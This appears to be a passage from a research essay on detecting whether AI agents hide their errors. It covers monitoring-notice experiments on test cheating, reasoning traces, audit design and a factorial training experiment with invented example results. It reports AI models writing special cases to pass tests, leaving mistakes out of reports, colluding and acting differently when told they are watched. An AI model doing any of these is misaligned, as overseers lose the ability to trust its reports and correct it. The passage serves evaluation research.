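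In the first three models tested, false claims were close to zero under neutral requests but reached 85% when the request forced a choice between answers. The failure was visible in both cases, so missing evidence can't easily explain the gap. But a forced choice may leave no room for an honest answer, and the tasks also differed between the two conditions. False claims made when the failure is clearly visible therefore reflect a mixture of concealment, compliance with the user and a poor format for reporting.

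Another test is to change how likely discovery seems. An agent that hides errors because it might get away with it should become more open when it expects a check. Ghosh added one sentence to the instructions for 60 of the impossible tasks and counted how often Sonnet cheated:

| Sentence added | Tasks with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
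| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases to pass tests | 1 |

The last sentence worked best although it mentions no observer, so the others may have worked partly by reminding the model what the developer wanted. In a follow-up, Ghosh told the model that the session was recorded but offered it a tool that was supposedly unrecorded. The model cheated on 4 tasks, compared with 6 when it had the notice but no tool and 24 when it had no notice, and it never used the tool to write a cheat. These results are hard to explain if the model behaves only when it thinks someone is watching. An evaluator who varies the chance of discovery also needs a control that mentions no observer, such as a plain request to report all errors.

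A lack of response doesn't rule out concealment either. The model may not believe the notice, or it may have learned in training to omit errors without considering whether anyone will check. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling AI agents that make market decisions that someone was monitoring them generally reduced collusion only slightly. In one condition, agents colluded more when told that their thoughts would be monitored.

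The agent's written reasoning can sometimes show whether it noticed an error. If the reasoning mentions the lost file and the report doesn't, the agent had the information and left it out, whatever its motive. Reasoning that never mentions the file is much less informative, particularly if training penalized such mentions, as in Google's accidental experiment. Some developers also hide the reasoning, and Ghosh could not examine it because Anthropic's interface omitted it by default.

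### Comparing training methods

These tests all assess one finished model. To find out whether a penalty changed the model's reporting, the evaluator also has to train several copies with the penalty and several without it, because chance alone made disclosure vary widely between Feng and colleagues' models.

The standard deviation across their 20 runs was 18.5 percentage points, so two models trained the same way would typically differ by about 26 points (18.5 × √2, the standard deviation of the difference). If other agents vary as much, an evaluator needs about 14 training runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point effect at the usual 5% threshold. Giving a single model more test questions doesn't reduce this number, because the variation comes from training.

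Suppose reports of errors fall after a change in training, and the drop persists across repeated runs. The table shows what else the evaluator should find if the agent is making fewer errors, and what they should find if it is hiding them.

| Why reports fell | Errors in an independent record | Share of planted errors reported | What should restore reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Fewer | Unchanged | Nothing, since there is less to report |
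| Ignorance | Same or more | Lower for subtle errors, unchanged for obvious ones | Making errors obvious |
| Lost reporting habit | Same | Lower for subtle and obvious errors | Asking about errors, or giving them a place in the report |
| Concealment | Same | Lowest where reporting costs most or discovery is least likely | Removing the cost, or making discovery certain |

Real agents may both make fewer errors and report a smaller share of them. The last two rows are also hard to tell apart in a finished model, because an agent that stays silent automatically may do so even when it is told that its errors will certainly be discovered. An evaluator can distinguish these cases only by controlling what the agent could gain from silence during training.

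### An experiment that would separate them

A factorial experiment tests every combination of two or more factors. Here, the factors would be how the developer treats mistakes and whether the developer can find mistakes that the agent doesn't report (auditability).

| Treatment | Developer sees only the agent's report | Developer sees an independent record |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes left in | No change | No change |
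| Filtering | Drops runs that admit a mistake | Drops every run with a mistake |
| Masking | Masks only the mistakes the agent admitted | Masks every mistake |
| Penalty | Penalizes only the mistakes the agent admitted | Penalizes every mistake, reported or not |

Auditability matters even when mistakes are not penalized. Suppose 100 successful runs each contain a repaired mistake, and half of the reports mention it. A filter that screens out mistakes by checking only the reports removes the 50 runs whose reports mention the mistake and keeps the other 50. Fine-tuning on the remaining runs then teaches the model to leave mistakes out of its reports.

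In the right-hand column, the developer must not choose which runs to check based on what the agent admits. The 2026 study *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* found that a simulated reward-maximizing agent left things out when its own report triggered the checks. A minimum rate of checks that didn't depend on the report restored honesty. Real language models moved in the same direction, though less strongly when they had to learn the rule over several rounds.

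After training, every model would take the same tests. Evaluators would record everything each model does on ordinary tasks and count how many mistakes it makes and how many it repairs. Some of these tasks should have a different structure from those in training, because human studies suggest that error-free training does most of its harm on such tasks. Evaluators would also plant errors, some obvious and some subtle, and measure what share the model reports, both with and without a direct question.

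Concealment would show up as an interaction, which means that the effect of the penalty depends on auditability. Here are invented results for the share of obvious planted errors that the models report:

| | Report only | Independent record |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes left in | 70% | 70% |
| Penalty | 30% | 65% |

The penalty lowers reporting by 40 points when silence avoids it but by only 5 when silence gains nothing, so the interaction is 35 points. Because the errors are obvious, failure to notice them is unlikely to explain the drop, and a general loss of the reporting habit should have appeared in both columns. If reporting had instead fallen to 30% in both columns, the interaction would be zero, and the penalty would have weakened reporting even when the agent had nothing to gain from silence.

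An interaction is harder to detect than a simple difference because it combines the noise from four groups of models. If runs vary as much as before, detecting an interaction of 35 points would take about 9 training runs per group, and detecting one of 20 points would take about 27. That many runs is practical for small models but would be very expensive for the largest.
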